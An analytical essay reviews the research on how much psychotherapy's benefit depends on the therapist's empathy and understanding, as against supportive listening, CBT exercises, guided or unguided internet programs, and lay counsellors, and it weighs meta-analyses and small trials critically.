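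The experiment also creates a problem for the conversation analysts, who judge a reflection's success partly by whether the client agrees with it, because Garfinkel's students agreed with random answers. Paula rejected her therapist's guess, but it was about her own feelings, which she knew best. The students had asked a supposed expert what to do and assumed he had reasons for his answers. Clients can probably correct a wrong reply much more easily when it is about what they feel than when it tells them what to do.

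The therapist Werner Mendel tried something similar with real patients in 1964. According to the American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 2*, he gave four people in intensive therapy the same six interpretations, about a month apart. One was "You seem to live your life as though you are apologizing all the time." The patient's anxiety fell in 20 of the 24 instances. The essay concludes that an interpretation only needs to be plausible, because people get relief from having a name and an explanation for experiences that had seemed senseless.

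That may be so, but four patients are too few to establish it. To interpret the 20 out of 24 result, we would also need to know how often the same patients' anxiety fell after an interpretation made to fit them, or after an ordinary remark. The patients also already had a relationship with their therapist, and may have taken comfort from that rather than from the words. Mendel acknowledged in *The phenomenon of interpretation* that because interventions take place within a relationship, one can never be quite certain that they caused the change that follows. He added that interpretations sometimes raise anxiety.

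### Supportive therapy

The best evidence on listening and reflecting alone comes from non-directive supportive therapy. *Telephone-delivered psychotherapy for rural-dwelling older adults with generalized anxiety disorder* describes a version in which the therapist is warm and accepting and reflects what the client says, but gives no advice and teaches no coping skills. If listening and reflecting can treat anything by themselves, this therapy should have an effect.

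Listening and reflecting do seem to help with depression by themselves. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues pooled 31 studies in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (2012) and found an effect of g = 0.58 against control groups. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) pooled 48 trials with 5,075 participants and found an effect of 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.72. Results vary a good deal between trials, and a new trial could plausibly find anything from no effect to a very large one.

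Other therapies do slightly better than supportive therapy, by an effect size of 0.20 in the 2012 analysis and 0.21 in the 2024 one. National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis* explains how Cuijpers and colleagues used such figures to divide up the improvement of people in therapy. They attributed 33.3% to things that would have happened anyway, 49.6% to what supportive therapy provides, and 17.1% to the specific techniques of other therapies. These percentages match the result of adding effect sizes of about 0.39 for people who got neither, 0.58 for supportive therapy and 0.20 for technique, which total 1.17. Cuijpers and colleagues are right to warn against taking the split too literally, because it adds together results from different trials with different patients.

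Even the 17.1% may overstate the effect of technique. Many researchers include supportive therapy only as a comparison for the treatment they favor, and the difference between supportive therapy and other therapies disappeared when Cuijpers and colleagues controlled for the researchers' allegiance. Similarly, in the 14 comparisons in the 2024 analysis where supportive therapy was not the control, it trailed other therapies by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the control versions may have been "intent-to-fail" treatments, designed to be weak. *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* likewise faults trials that use loosely defined counselling as a comparison for a preferred treatment.

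*Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, which links 198 studies through their shared comparison groups, found one result that doesn't fit this explanation. Interpersonal therapy, which works on the patient's current relationships, beat supportive therapy by d = 0.30. Still, if leaving out advice, exercises and interpretation reduces the benefit by at most a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, they can't account for most of therapy's effect on depression.

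Supportive therapy is passive only in that the therapist does little teaching or directing, so it isn't evidence that passive reflection works. *Interpersonal vs. supportive group psychotherapy for depression attributed to work stress* describes a planned trial in which supportive therapy has its own manual. The therapists, who have finished or nearly finished their psychotherapy training, take a further two-day course in the supportive method, with booster workshops and regular supervision. The manual forbids cognitive, behavioural and psychodynamic techniques, but the therapists are supposed to draw out feelings, encourage patients, give them hope, help them feel understood and teach them something about their condition.

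A therapist can't do most of this without understanding what the patient means. She has to notice when someone is close to tears, and judge whether encouragement will sound kind or glib. So the trials of supportive therapy show that a helper can do a lot of good without adding techniques, but they don't show how much of that good depends on her understanding the patient.

Subtracting the effect of expressive writing, about 0.1, from the effect of supportive therapy, about 0.5, doesn't isolate the value of an understanding listener. The people in the supportive therapy trials were depressed, while many of the writers were well. Supportive therapy also lasted longer and was often compared with weaker controls than writing about a neutral topic. Even in a fair comparison, the difference would include the effects of the therapist's company, attention and encouragement as well as her understanding.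 A chatbot that only listens could help separate these effects, because it can keep someone company without understanding what they mean.

When a trial uses supportive therapy as the control, both groups benefit from talking to an empathic therapist, so the difference between them doesn't show how well either treatment would work if the therapist understood less. In *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression*, for example, research assistants with graduate training give the control group emotional support and help with solving problems, and monitor symptoms and school attendance. The researchers chose this comparison to account for the benefit of talking to an empathic therapist.

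## How much a therapist's empathy changes the outcome

Clients of more empathic therapists tend to improve more. In 2018, Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples totaling 6,138 clients and found a mean correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome (95% confidence interval .23 to .33). They used measures of how well therapists understand their clients, which may be why they found a link that doesn't appear when researchers count how often therapists reflect back what clients say.

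### What a correlation of .28 amounts to

To turn r into d, imagine two groups of clients. In one, the therapists are one standard deviation less empathic than average, and in the other they are one standard deviation more empathic. The groups are two standard deviations apart in empathy, so on average their outcomes differ by

2 × .28 = .56 standard deviations.

This is measured against the spread of outcomes among all clients. An effect size d uses the spread within each group, which is a little smaller because everyone in a group has an equally empathic therapist:

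√(1 − .28²) = .96

d = .56 / .96 = .58

Empathy is associated with about 8% (.28²) of the variation in outcomes. The depression questionnaire in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 6 points, so clients whose therapist is one standard deviation more empathic than average would end about 1.7 points lower.

This 0.58 is the difference in outcome between clients of fairly empathic therapists and clients of fairly unempathic ones, whereas the effect of therapy as a whole, g = 0.77, is the difference between people who had therapy and people who did not. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that most of therapy's effect comes from empathy. The 0.58 also depends on how much the two groups of therapists differ in empathy. If they were only one standard deviation apart, the same correlation would give a d of 0.29.

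How strongly empathy predicts outcomes also varies a lot between samples. In their 2011 review of 59 samples, Elliott and colleagues estimated that about 73% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Empathy predicted outcomes about equally well in all types of therapy, although they had expected the type to explain some of the variation. In 2002 they had seen signs that empathy mattered more in CBT, but the 2011 review didn't confirm this.

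That is some evidence against the idea that empathy matters less when therapy consists of exercises. But the type of therapy only roughly indicates what happens in a session. A CBT therapist may listen for half an hour before she suggests an exercise, and a client's rating of her empathy covers both the listening and the exercise.

### Being understood and feeling understood

The 2011 review also compared the different ways of measuring empathy. The last column below is the square of the correlation.

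| Who or what measures the therapist's empathy | Effects | Mean correlation with outcome (r) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | 38 | .32 | 10% |
| An outside observer | 27 | .25 | 6% |
| The therapist | 11 | .20 | 4% |
| A test of empathic accuracy | 5 | .08 | 0.6% |

Clients' ratings predicted outcomes better than accuracy tests did, and the difference was statistically significant. The 2018 review also found that ratings were the better predictor. It is odd that accuracy tests, the most direct measure of understanding, predicted outcomes worst, but five effects are too few to show that accuracy is useless.

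One reason may be that the tests don't measure the kind of understanding a therapist uses. Mark's therapist could correctly predict how he would fill in a symptom list and still respond to his story about Christmas with a remark about money. A better method is to play back a recording of the session and compare what the therapist thinks the client felt at each point with what the client reports feeling. As of 2011, nobody had used this method to predict outcomes. Nook and Zaki cite newer work in which the effect of a therapist's accuracy depended on the treatment and on whether the client's emotions were positive or negative.

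Another reason is that understanding does little good if the therapist keeps it to herself. Rogers made this point when he listed the client's awareness of the therapist's empathy as a separate condition for change. A therapist who understands Mark perfectly but never shows it would still get a perfect score on an accuracy test.

Clients' ratings of empathy may also partly measure whether they like the therapist. Elliott and colleagues cite an early review by Gurman in which ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated .62 with ratings of genuineness and .53 with ratings of regard for the client. A client who likes the therapist may rate everything highly, including how much the therapist has helped. Some of the studies used client satisfaction as the outcome, and empathy predicted general measures like this slightly better than it predicted other outcomes. But liking can't fully explain the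 link between empathy and outcome, because outside observers' ratings predicted outcomes almost as well as clients' ratings did.

Therapists are not very good at telling how a client sees the relationship. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) found a correlation of only .36 between clients' and therapists' ratings of their alliance. Clients rated it 0.63 standard deviations higher than therapists did. So a therapist may well be wrong about whether she has connected with a client.

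There is therefore much better evidence linking outcomes to whether clients feel understood than to whether they are understood, which weakens the case that therapy requires a deep and accurate picture of the client's mind. But feeling understood and being understood are probably connected. Garfinkel's students felt understood by random answers for one session. Clients in the 2018 review averaged 25 sessions, according to the website Mad in America, and Mark would be unlikely to keep feeling understood for that long by someone who kept getting him wrong.

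### Whether empathy causes the improvement

Suppose Mark's panic eases in the third week of therapy because he found a better job. He may credit his therapist and rate her as more understanding in the fourth week than in the first. Across many clients, this would produce a correlation between rated empathy and outcome even if empathy had no effect.

Some clients are also easier to understand. Elliott and colleagues cite a 1967 study by Kiesler and others in which therapists showed more empathy towards brighter, less disturbed clients, who might have done better with any therapist. In the 2018 review, they suggested that empathy may be "at least as much a client variable as it is a therapist variable".

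Randomly assigning clients to empathic and unempathic therapists would test whether empathy causes improvement, but Elliott and colleagues think this would be unethical because professional codes require therapists to be empathic. They mention studies that used statistical models to work out whether empathy or improvement came first, but conclude only that the evidence is compatible with empathy causing improvement.

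Research on the working alliance gives some indirect evidence about the effect of empathy. Flückiger (2018) reports that, across more than 300 studies, clients with a better alliance had better outcomes. The link held whoever rated the alliance and across different kinds of treatment, including treatment over the internet. It also held across patients with different characteristics at the start and did not weaken when researchers accounted for those differences, which suggests that it doesn't exist only because healthier people get on better with their therapists. It could still arise because people warm to a therapist once they begin to recover.

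Comparing one client's sessions with each other addresses more of these doubts. If Mark rated the alliance after each session, we could see whether his anxiety fell further after the sessions he rated above his own average. His upbringing, intelligence and original symptoms don't change from week to week, so they couldn't explain the difference. Something else, such as a callback after an audition, might still both raise his rating and lower his anxiety.

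Experiments that vary the therapist's style with the same client provide better evidence still, because the therapist decides when the style changes. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes a 1985 experiment by Patterson and Forgatch in which clinicians switched between directing and reflecting during a session. Clients resisted more when the clinician was directing than when the clinician was reflecting. *MINT Virtual Forum 2021* (Miller, 2021) describes a similar experiment in which the counselling style changed every 12 minutes. Clients spoke more in favour of changing their behaviour during the stretches of motivational interviewing than during the others.

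These experiments show that a therapist's style almost immediately affects what clients say. They don't show that the clients got better afterwards, and motivational interviewing involves more than empathy. Still, the results make it harder to believe that the whole correlation comes from clients who were improving anyway.

### How much therapists differ

If empathy matters and some therapists have more of it, some therapists should get better results. They do, but the differences are modest. *Therapist Effects* (Hill and Castonguay, 2017) summarises research in which differences between therapists accounted for about 5% to 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes. Most of the rest was between clients of the same therapist. Most therapists got similar results, but 15% to 20% were consistently more effective and another 15% to 20% consistently less effective. The data come mainly from short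 treatments at university counselling centres and in managed care.

The less effective therapists did worse than their colleagues, but this does not mean their clients would have done better without a therapist.

These figures also limit how much a therapist's empathy can matter if it is a fixed quality that she brings to every client. A fixed quality can't explain more of the variation in outcomes than the share that lies between therapists. If that share is 8%, the correlation between empathy and outcomes can't be higher than √.08, or .28. If it is 5%, the maximum is .22. The correlation that Elliott and colleagues found is therefore at or above the maximum. Either empathy explains all the differences in outcomes between therapists, or some of the correlation has another source, such as therapists understanding some of their clients better than others. The second is much more likely, although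 the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different clients.

Researchers have not yet shown that empathy explains why some therapists do better than others. Hill and Castonguay report good evidence that the ability to form an alliance and a set of interpersonal skills help explain the differences. Those skills include warmth and empathy, but also persuasiveness, hopefulness and staying focused on the client's problem. Therapists' experience, theoretical orientation and self-rated interpersonal skills did not explain the differences. In at least one study, researchers measured the interpersonal skills outside therapy, so clients who were getting better could not have inflated the scores. But we can't tell how much of the result was due to empathy rather than, say, hopefulness.

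Therapists in general don't seem to be close to the limit of human empathy. *Effective Psychotherapists* (Miller and Moyers, 2021) cites a 1960 study by Hans Strupp in which fewer than 5% of 2,474 responses from 126 psychiatrists showed even mild warmth. It also cites a recent study of social workers in which high empathy was uncommon. Neither study used a fair sample of today's therapists, and warmth is not the same as understanding. But if therapy worked only when the helper understood the client about as deeply as a person can, it would be hard to explain why ordinary therapists help as much as they do.

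### Nine counsellors and a self-help book

Therapists' empathy and clients' improvement can be positively correlated even if improvement dips in the middle of the empathy range. Suppose that clients of therapists at five levels of empathy, from lowest to highest, improve by 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5 points. Clients at the lowest level do better than those at the next two, yet the correlation is .70, because it only measures how well a straight line fits. To look for a dip, we need to know how clients do at the low end of empathy, preferably compared with people who had no therapist.

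William Miller, the psychologist who developed motivational interviewing, made such a comparison by accident. In 1980, he, Taylor and West were testing behaviour therapy for problem drinkers. They trained nine counsellors in the techniques and in empathic listening. Three supervisors observed the counsellors and independently ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The researchers assigned clients to counsellors at random and gave another group a self-help book to follow at home.

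On average, the counsellors did no better than the book. In a later talk, William R. Miller gives success rates of 61% for the counsellors and 60% for the book. But individual counsellors' rates ranged from 25% to 100%. According to *Featured Research*, a page on Miller's website, five did better than the book, one did the same and three did worse. The counsellor whom all three supervisors ranked first had the 100% rate.

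Clients of more empathic counsellors drank less. Miller and Rose give a correlation between empathy and drinking of .82 at six months, .71 after a year and .51 after two. The design is stronger than most in this field. Clients were randomly assigned to counsellors, so easier clients did not systematically end up with the more empathic ones. Supervisors ranked the counsellors' empathy before they knew the outcomes, so grateful clients could not affect the ranking.

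The main weakness is that the study had only nine counsellors. If we treat each counsellor as one data point, the 95% confidence interval around .82 runs from roughly .34 to .96, and the interval around the two-year figure includes zero. The researchers also hadn't expected the finding, and surprising results from small studies often shrink when the studies are repeated.

Luck could also explain why three counsellors did worse than the book. In a made-up example where each of the nine counsellors sees eight clients and has a true success rate of 60%, an average of between three and four counsellors would fall below 60%. There would also be a better than one in three chance that at least one succeeded with two clients or fewer. But luck would not explain why the counsellors' success rates followed their order of empathy, so the ranking is better evidence than the count of three.

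If the result is nevertheless real, a defender of the either-or claim could say that it looks like a dip, where clients do worse with partial understanding than with none. A book can't understand its readers, yet 60% of them succeeded. The weakest counsellors had all passed empathy training, so they presumably understood their clients in part, but their clients did worse than the book's readers. The best counsellors understood their clients most and had the best results.

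But if success followed the ranking closely, only the bottom third of counsellors did worse than the book, and those in the middle, who resemble a helper of middling ability, did at least as well as it. We also don't know what the bottom three did wrong. They might have misread their clients, as the either-or claim requires, or understood them well enough but been cold or argumentative.

### Misunderstanding or confrontation

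In *Is low therapist empathy toxic?* (2013), Moyers and Miller draw on this and later research to argue that counsellors with high empathy succeed more often whatever their theoretical orientation, while low empathy and confrontation are associated with more dropout, more relapse and less change. They want clinics to hire and train counsellors for empathic listening, partly to prevent harm. Some of the evidence comes from outside Miller's group. He describes a 1981 study by Valle in which clients of counsellors with poor interpersonal skills relapsed two to four times as often as clients of the most skilled.

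Miller goes further in his talk, saying that clients of low-empathy therapists did worse than people who had no treatment. His 1980 study can't show this, because everyone in the comparison group had a book that worked as well as the average counsellor. Clients who did worse than that group could still have done better than people with no treatment.

Moyers and Miller also treat low empathy and confrontation together, and addiction counselling in the United States had a confrontational tradition. Nook and Zaki invent an example that shows why the distinction matters. Charles, who smokes a lot of cannabis, has lost his job and is worried about money. His therapist presses him to say how much he spends on cannabis, and when he says $50 a month, argues that he should therefore smoke less. Charles replies that thinking about this makes him feel bad about himself and want to smoke more. The therapist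 keeps arguing, and Charles leaves. The therapist is right about the facts and about the link between money and smoking, but drives Charles away by arguing with him and ignoring how he feels.

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in a confrontational style, the same check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list. Clients in the client-centred version spoke in favour of changing about twice as much as those in the confrontational version, and resisted about half as much. According to Miller and Rose, the same counsellors delivered both styles, so a counsellor's general ability could not explain the difference.

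The more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more the client drank over the following year. This is only a correlation, and a client determined to go on drinking may provoke more confrontation. With both counselling styles combined, people who got a check-up straight away cut down more than those on the waiting list. So the trial gives reason to avoid confrontation, but it doesn't show that confrontation is worse than no help.

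Other studies suggest that poor results are concentrated among a few therapists. Project MATCH tested three treatments for alcohol problems with 1,726 clients. Its therapists' results differed even though they followed manuals under close supervision. But William R. Miller notes that some of the differences disappeared when the researchers left out one or two therapists with exceptionally poor results. This looks more like a minimum level of empathy that most therapists meet than a steady improvement in outcomes as empathy rises, though nobody showed that the excluded therapists lacked empathy. Therapists' results varied more in the treatment based on motivational interviewing, where empathy is a larger part of the method.

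Two results in the 2011 review by Elliott and colleagues are also loosely consistent with a low threshold. Empathy predicted outcomes more strongly among less experienced therapists, as we would expect if more of them were still near the threshold, but the pattern was not statistically significant when the reviewers counted each sample once. In a 1973 study by Mitchell and others, most therapists scored below the level of empathy that researchers then considered the minimum for effective therapy. Their clients had modest results, and slightly more empathy made no clear difference. If partial understanding did serious harm, those clients should have done worse.

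These studies show that an unsympathetic or combative counsellor can do worse than a book, at least with people who drink too much. They don't show that partly understanding a client is worse than not understanding them at all. To test that, a study would need to include a kind listener who didn't try to guess what the client thought or felt. None of these did, and a book is not an equivalent comparison.

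### When more empathy gets in the way

So far, more empathy has seemed to help or, at worst, make no difference. Nook and Zaki argue that its effect depends on which part of empathy we mean. They use the example of Betsy, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder and washes her hands for hours every day because she is afraid of germs. In exposure therapy, she deliberately does what she fears and learns that she can bear it. She and her therapist agree that she will hold a doorknob for 15 minutes and then not wash her hands until her next meal.

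Betsy's distress has to rise before it can fall. If her therapist shares too much of it, she will also want it to stop, and may reassure Betsy or let her stop early. Both of them would feel better for a while, but Betsy would conclude that she can't cope with doorknobs. Nook and Zaki therefore think the therapist should hold back her affect sharing during the exercise. She still needs to mentalize to notice the small ways Betsy might avoid the task, such as loosening her grip. She also needs empathic concern for how Betsy will be in a year rather than in the next five minutes.

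Nook and Zaki's opposite example is motivational interviewing. A better therapist for Charles would say that quitting smoking is hard, ask what he likes about it, and listen as he works out that it calms him, costs him money and keeps him from finding a job. Nook and Zaki suggest she let herself feel some of his shame and frustration, so that she means it when she says she can feel how difficult his situation is.

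Several studies support the first half of this argument, finding that therapists who describe themselves as more empathic deliver exposure therapy less well. But therapists don't judge their own empathy very reliably, and these studies measured how well they delivered the treatment, not whether patients recovered. Nook and Zaki admit that the evidence for the second half is much weaker and that motivational interviewing may work without much affect sharing. Empathic therapists do get better results with motivational interviewing, but the empathy in those studies is mostly the accurate understanding that Rogers described, which is closer to mentalizing. Nook and Zaki also say that several claims in their model are untested.

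Some clients also don't respond well to open displays of empathy. Elliott and colleagues quote a 1986 review in which patients who were very sensitive, suspicious or hostile to authority did relatively poorly with especially empathic and involved therapists. They answer that a truly empathic therapist would notice this and keep more distance. That is reasonable advice, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any display of empathy that fails can count as a lack of empathy.

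Nook and Zaki's distinction avoids some of this problem, because researchers could measure the three parts of empathy separately and see which predicts recovery. On their account, Betsy's therapist should understand her as well as possible but share less of her fear. This doesn't weaken the case for accurate understanding, but at least while Betsy is holding the doorknob, it counts against the idea that a helper must feel what the client feels.

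## Treatment by books, programs and lay helpers

Many people do CBT exercises alone, from a book or a website, or with a helper who has had only brief training. Betsy, by contrast, had a therapist beside her when she held the doorknob. In the 1980 drinking study, people given a self-help book did as well as those who saw the average counsellor. If that is true more widely, a good deal of therapy works with much less understanding than the either-or claim allows.

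### A thought record, step by step

A thought record is a CBT worksheet for checking an upsetting thought against the evidence. Suppose Mark fills one in after Christmas, following the instructions in a book.

| Step | What Mark might write | What the step takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the situation | "Dad asked my brother about his job, then asked me if I needed money" | Instructions |
| 2. Name the feeling and rate it | "Ashamed, 80 out of 100" | Instructions, perhaps with a list of feelings |
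| 3. Write down the thought | "He thinks I'm a failure" | Instructions and an example, because people often write a feeling or a question instead |
| 4. List the evidence for it | "He never asks about my auditions" | Instructions |
| 5. List the evidence against it | Nothing, at first | Standard questions, or someone who doesn't already believe the thought |
| 6. Write a fairer thought | "He worries about my income, which isn't the same thing" | Instructions, and some honesty from Mark |
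| 7. Rate the feeling again | "Ashamed, 75" | Instructions, and someone to work out why it has barely changed |

Mark can do most of this on his own. He gets stuck at step 5 because he believes the thought. A question in the book about what he would say to a friend in his position may be enough to help him past it. A friend who remembered that Mark's father once drove two hours to see him in a play would help more, but that takes a good memory more than deep insight.

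Understanding would help most at Step 7. Mark may be hurt less by the thought that his father considers him a failure than by the thought that his father is right. A perceptive therapist might guess this. A book can take a cruder approach and tell readers whose rating has barely changed to ask themselves, "If it were true, what would that say about me?", a question CBT therapists also use. With the book, Mark has to work out what is hurting him on his own, so the question helps only if he answers it seriously, and nobody will notice if he doesn't.

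The worksheet doesn't address two further problems. Mark has to decide what to do next, such as whether to raise the subject with his father, which depends on what his father is like. He also has to keep filling in worksheets for several weeks, even on evenings when he would rather not.

### Programs that nobody guides

Internet CBT puts lessons and exercises online. In a guided program, a professional or a trained lay person discusses the treatment with the user, usually in short messages or calls. In an unguided program, users may get technical help and automatic reminders, but nobody discusses the treatment with them.

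*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) combined the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials, in which programs averaged eight sessions over nine weeks. The outcome was the score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. After treatment, users of unguided programs scored 2.5 points lower than people on a waiting list (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) and 0.9 points lower than people in usual care (roughly 0.15 standard deviations). Six months after the trials began, the small advantage over usual care was still about one point.

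Other estimates for depression are similar or higher. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 34 trials and found an effect on depression of g = 0.31 against control groups, or 0.23 after adjusting for trials that probably went unpublished. The unadjusted effect on anxiety was 0.45.

A newer analysis, *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025), covers more conditions. It pooled 168 trials with 22,144 patients, all of whom had a diagnosis confirmed by interview. Most of the programs used CBT, and most of the control groups were waiting lists. The figures below are effect sizes (g) with 95% confidence intervals.

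| Condition | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.05) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.29) |
| Depression | 0.72 (0.45 to 0.98) | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.78) |
| Social anxiety | 0.72 (0.37 to 1.06) | 0.88 (0.70 to 1.06) |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.59 (0.13 to 1.05) | 0.77 (0.48 to 1.06) |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.79 (−0.63 to 2.22) | 0.80 (0.35 to 1.25) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.19 (−0.35 to 0.74) | 0.67 (0.34 to 1.00) |
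| Panic disorder | Too few trials | 1.12 (0.83 to 1.41) |
| Specific phobias | Too few trials | 1.11 (0.19 to 2.04) |

The effect of unguided programs fell to 0.38 for depression but stayed at 0.90 for insomnia when compared with usual care. Insomnia perhaps provides the strongest evidence that treatment can work without a helper.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Harrer's team rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for six of the eight conditions. When they kept only the trials at low risk of bias, no unguided effect remained significant, partly because there are few such trials. The term "unguided" is also loose, since everyone in these trials had been through a diagnostic interview and many programs sent reminders or encouragement. Programs that sent neither had smaller effects, 0.47 for depression and 0.74 for insomnia.

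An editorial, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Psychotherapy*, calls at least a little human contact "essential" for self-guided treatment to work. That claim looks too strong for depression and insomnia, unless we count the contact that comes with joining a trial.

### What a guide adds

In the analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, people with a guide ended treatment 0.8 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower on the PHQ-9 than people without one. Symptoms fell by at least half in 48% of people with a guide and 37% of those without. By six months, the two groups' average scores no longer differed detectably.

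Trials that compare the two formats directly find small differences for other conditions too. In *Guided versus self guided internet delivered cognitive behavioural therapy*, Oey, McDonald and colleagues found an advantage of 0.16 for guidance across 11 trials in anxiety and related disorders. *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* found an advantage of 0.26 for eating disorders. Harrer's team found almost no difference between guided and unguided trials, but those trials differ in many other ways. The gap was wider in a single trial that tested both versions of the depression program deprexis, which had an effect of 0.65 without a guide and 1.13 with one.

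The average also obscures large differences by severity. Karyotaki's team used their model to predict results for four invented patients. A man who starts with a mild score of 8 would end 1.2 points lower with an unguided program than in usual care, and a guide would add nothing. A woman who starts with a severe score of 25 would end 1.1 points lower with the program alone, and a guide would lower her score by another 2.2. So the exercises seem to help everyone about equally, while a guide seems to help more when depression is more severe. That makes sense if depression makes it hard to do the exercises.

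*Therapist-supported Internet-based cognitive behaviour therapy yields similar effects as face-to-face therapy* (Hedman-Lagerlöf, Carlbring and colleagues, 2023) pooled 31 trials with 3,053 participants that compared guided internet CBT with the same kind of therapy in person. Meeting in person had an advantage of g = 0.02 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.14). Twelve of the trials used group therapy, which gives each client less of the therapist's attention. In the other 19, where clients saw a therapist one-to-one, the advantage was 0.09, still indistinguishable from zero.

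This result is striking because the internet therapist usually sees only what the client types and replies with a few lines of feedback and encouragement. But the trials included only people willing to accept either format, so those who most wanted to talk to a person probably declined. Dropout ranged from none to 55%. Many conditions had only one or two trials, and generalized anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder had none. The result may also hold in routine care, since National Elf Service's *Internet-delivered CBT for depression* describes non-trial evidence of similar benefits from the two formats.

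### Keeping people at the task

The simplest explanation of how guides help is that they keep people from giving up. In Karyotaki's analysis, people with a guide completed 76% of their sessions on average, compared with 54% for people without one. Dropout from the trials differed less, at 25% with a guide and 29% without.

Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011), in *Supportive Accountability*, turned this into a theory. They argue that people stick with a program when they expect to account for what they have done to someone they regard as trustworthy, kind and knowledgeable. Suppose Mark and a coach agree that he will fill in two thought records a week and that she will ring on Thursdays. On the theory, the call helps if she does the following:

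- She asks about the worksheets, which he controls, and not whether his anxiety has gone down, which he doesn't. In research on organizations, holding people to account for results tends to upset them and make them comply less.
- She tells him in advance that she will ask. If he learns on Thursday that he has to explain himself, he will probably make excuses instead of thinking about what got in the way.
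- She explains why she is checking, and he has a say in the goals. If he feels controlled, he may do less than he would have done alone.

To do all this, she needs a record of what he has done, some knowledge of the program and enough tact not to sound like a supervisor. She doesn't need to know why his father's question hurt. Mohr and colleagues think that liking the coach probably strengthens the effect, but their model does not depend on it. They also expect highly motivated people to need less support.

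Guidance helps people finish these programs, though the effect is modest. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions* (Musiat, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) pooled 22 trials that randomly assigned people to guided or unguided versions. On average, 64% of people with a guide finished the program, against 52% without. An older review, cited in *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression*, found a much bigger gap for depression programs, with 72% of people finishing with a therapist's support, 65% with help from administrative staff and 26% with no support. The administrative staff came close to the therapists even though they offered no therapy. The review compared different trials with each other, however, so the 26% may partly reflect less committed users.

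The guide's training also seems to matter little. Musiat and colleagues mention three studies in which trained clinicians did no better than other supporters, and another in which feedback from fellow participants worked as well as feedback from counsellors, although people preferred the counsellors. In one study, however, more people finished when a therapist emailed them than when they had only technical help. Karyotaki's team saw no clear difference between guides who were lay people, psychology students or licensed therapists, but only five or six trials had guides who were lay people or licensed therapists. Andersson (2010) had already noted in *The promise and pitfalls of the internet for cognitive behavioral therapy* that non-clinicians could give the support, and that it made little difference which therapist a client had.

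It is less certain that accountability is the reason. In a trial that Musiat and colleagues describe, people with human support and people with automated support stuck to the program equally well, but those with human support had better results. Something other than persistence must have helped them, possibly feeling understood. People may also stop using a program because it isn't helping, in which case finishing is partly a sign of improvement rather than its cause.

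Researchers have cited the theory more often than they have tested it. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of programs with human support, 22 of which used the model to justify that support. All but one of the 22 described how they would hold users accountable, but 14 mentioned no way of building a bond, and few asked users whether they trusted their supporter. One trial, *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, measured accountability and found no significant difference between people with and without a coach. Many participants had dropped out by the time accountability was measured, so the trial could have missed an effect. But the uncoached users already felt fairly accountable, perhaps because the website prompted them to record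 their progress every week and gave them friendly feedback.

There is decent evidence that having someone check in helps, and that this person needn't be a therapist, but much less evidence about why it helps.

### Professors and lay counsellors

The guides in these trials had a program to follow. Hans Strupp, who had found little warmth in psychiatrists' replies in 1960, later tested how well untrained people could help through conversation alone. In *Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy* (1979), he and Suzanne Hadley compared highly experienced therapists, who treated 16 college students, with college professors, who treated 15. The students were mostly depressed, anxious and withdrawn. On average, those treated by professors improved as much as those treated by therapists, and both groups did slightly better than the controls.

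This study is too small to prove that training is useless, though people often cite it as proof. With 16 clients in one group and 15 in the other, the margin of error around a difference of zero is about 0.7 standard deviations either way, so the therapists could have been a good deal better or worse without the study detecting it. Strupp and Hadley also chose the professors for their ability to form understanding relationships.

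Larger trials come from countries with few therapists. In Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench program, lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, sit with clients on a bench outside a clinic and teach them to list their problems, choose one and plan how to tackle it. Dixon Chibanda and colleagues tested the program in a trial of 573 people at 24 clinics in Harare, published in 2016. After six months, 14% of those offered the program scored above the cutoff for depression symptoms, compared with 50% of those who got usual care with some added information and support.

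In Goa, India, Vikram Patel and colleagues (2017) tested the Healthy Activity Program with 495 adults who had moderately severe or severe depression. Lay counsellors helped those in the program plan and carry out worthwhile activities, an exercise at least as simple as a thought record. Three months later, 64% of them no longer had significant depression, compared with 39% of those who got only enhanced usual care. Both trials show that people without a clinical degree can treat depression, including fairly severe depression. But the treatment groups also got much more personal attention than the comparison groups, so the trials can't show how much the exercises contributed.

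But good results from lay helpers don't show how much empathy therapy needs, because lay helpers lack training, not empathy. A grandmother in Harare can see that someone is ashamed, as most people can, and she may know from experience what it means to owe rent or have a violent husband. She may well understand her clients better than a visiting psychiatrist would. If she gets good results, it could be because problem-solving needs little empathy or because she has plenty.

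### Which premises survive

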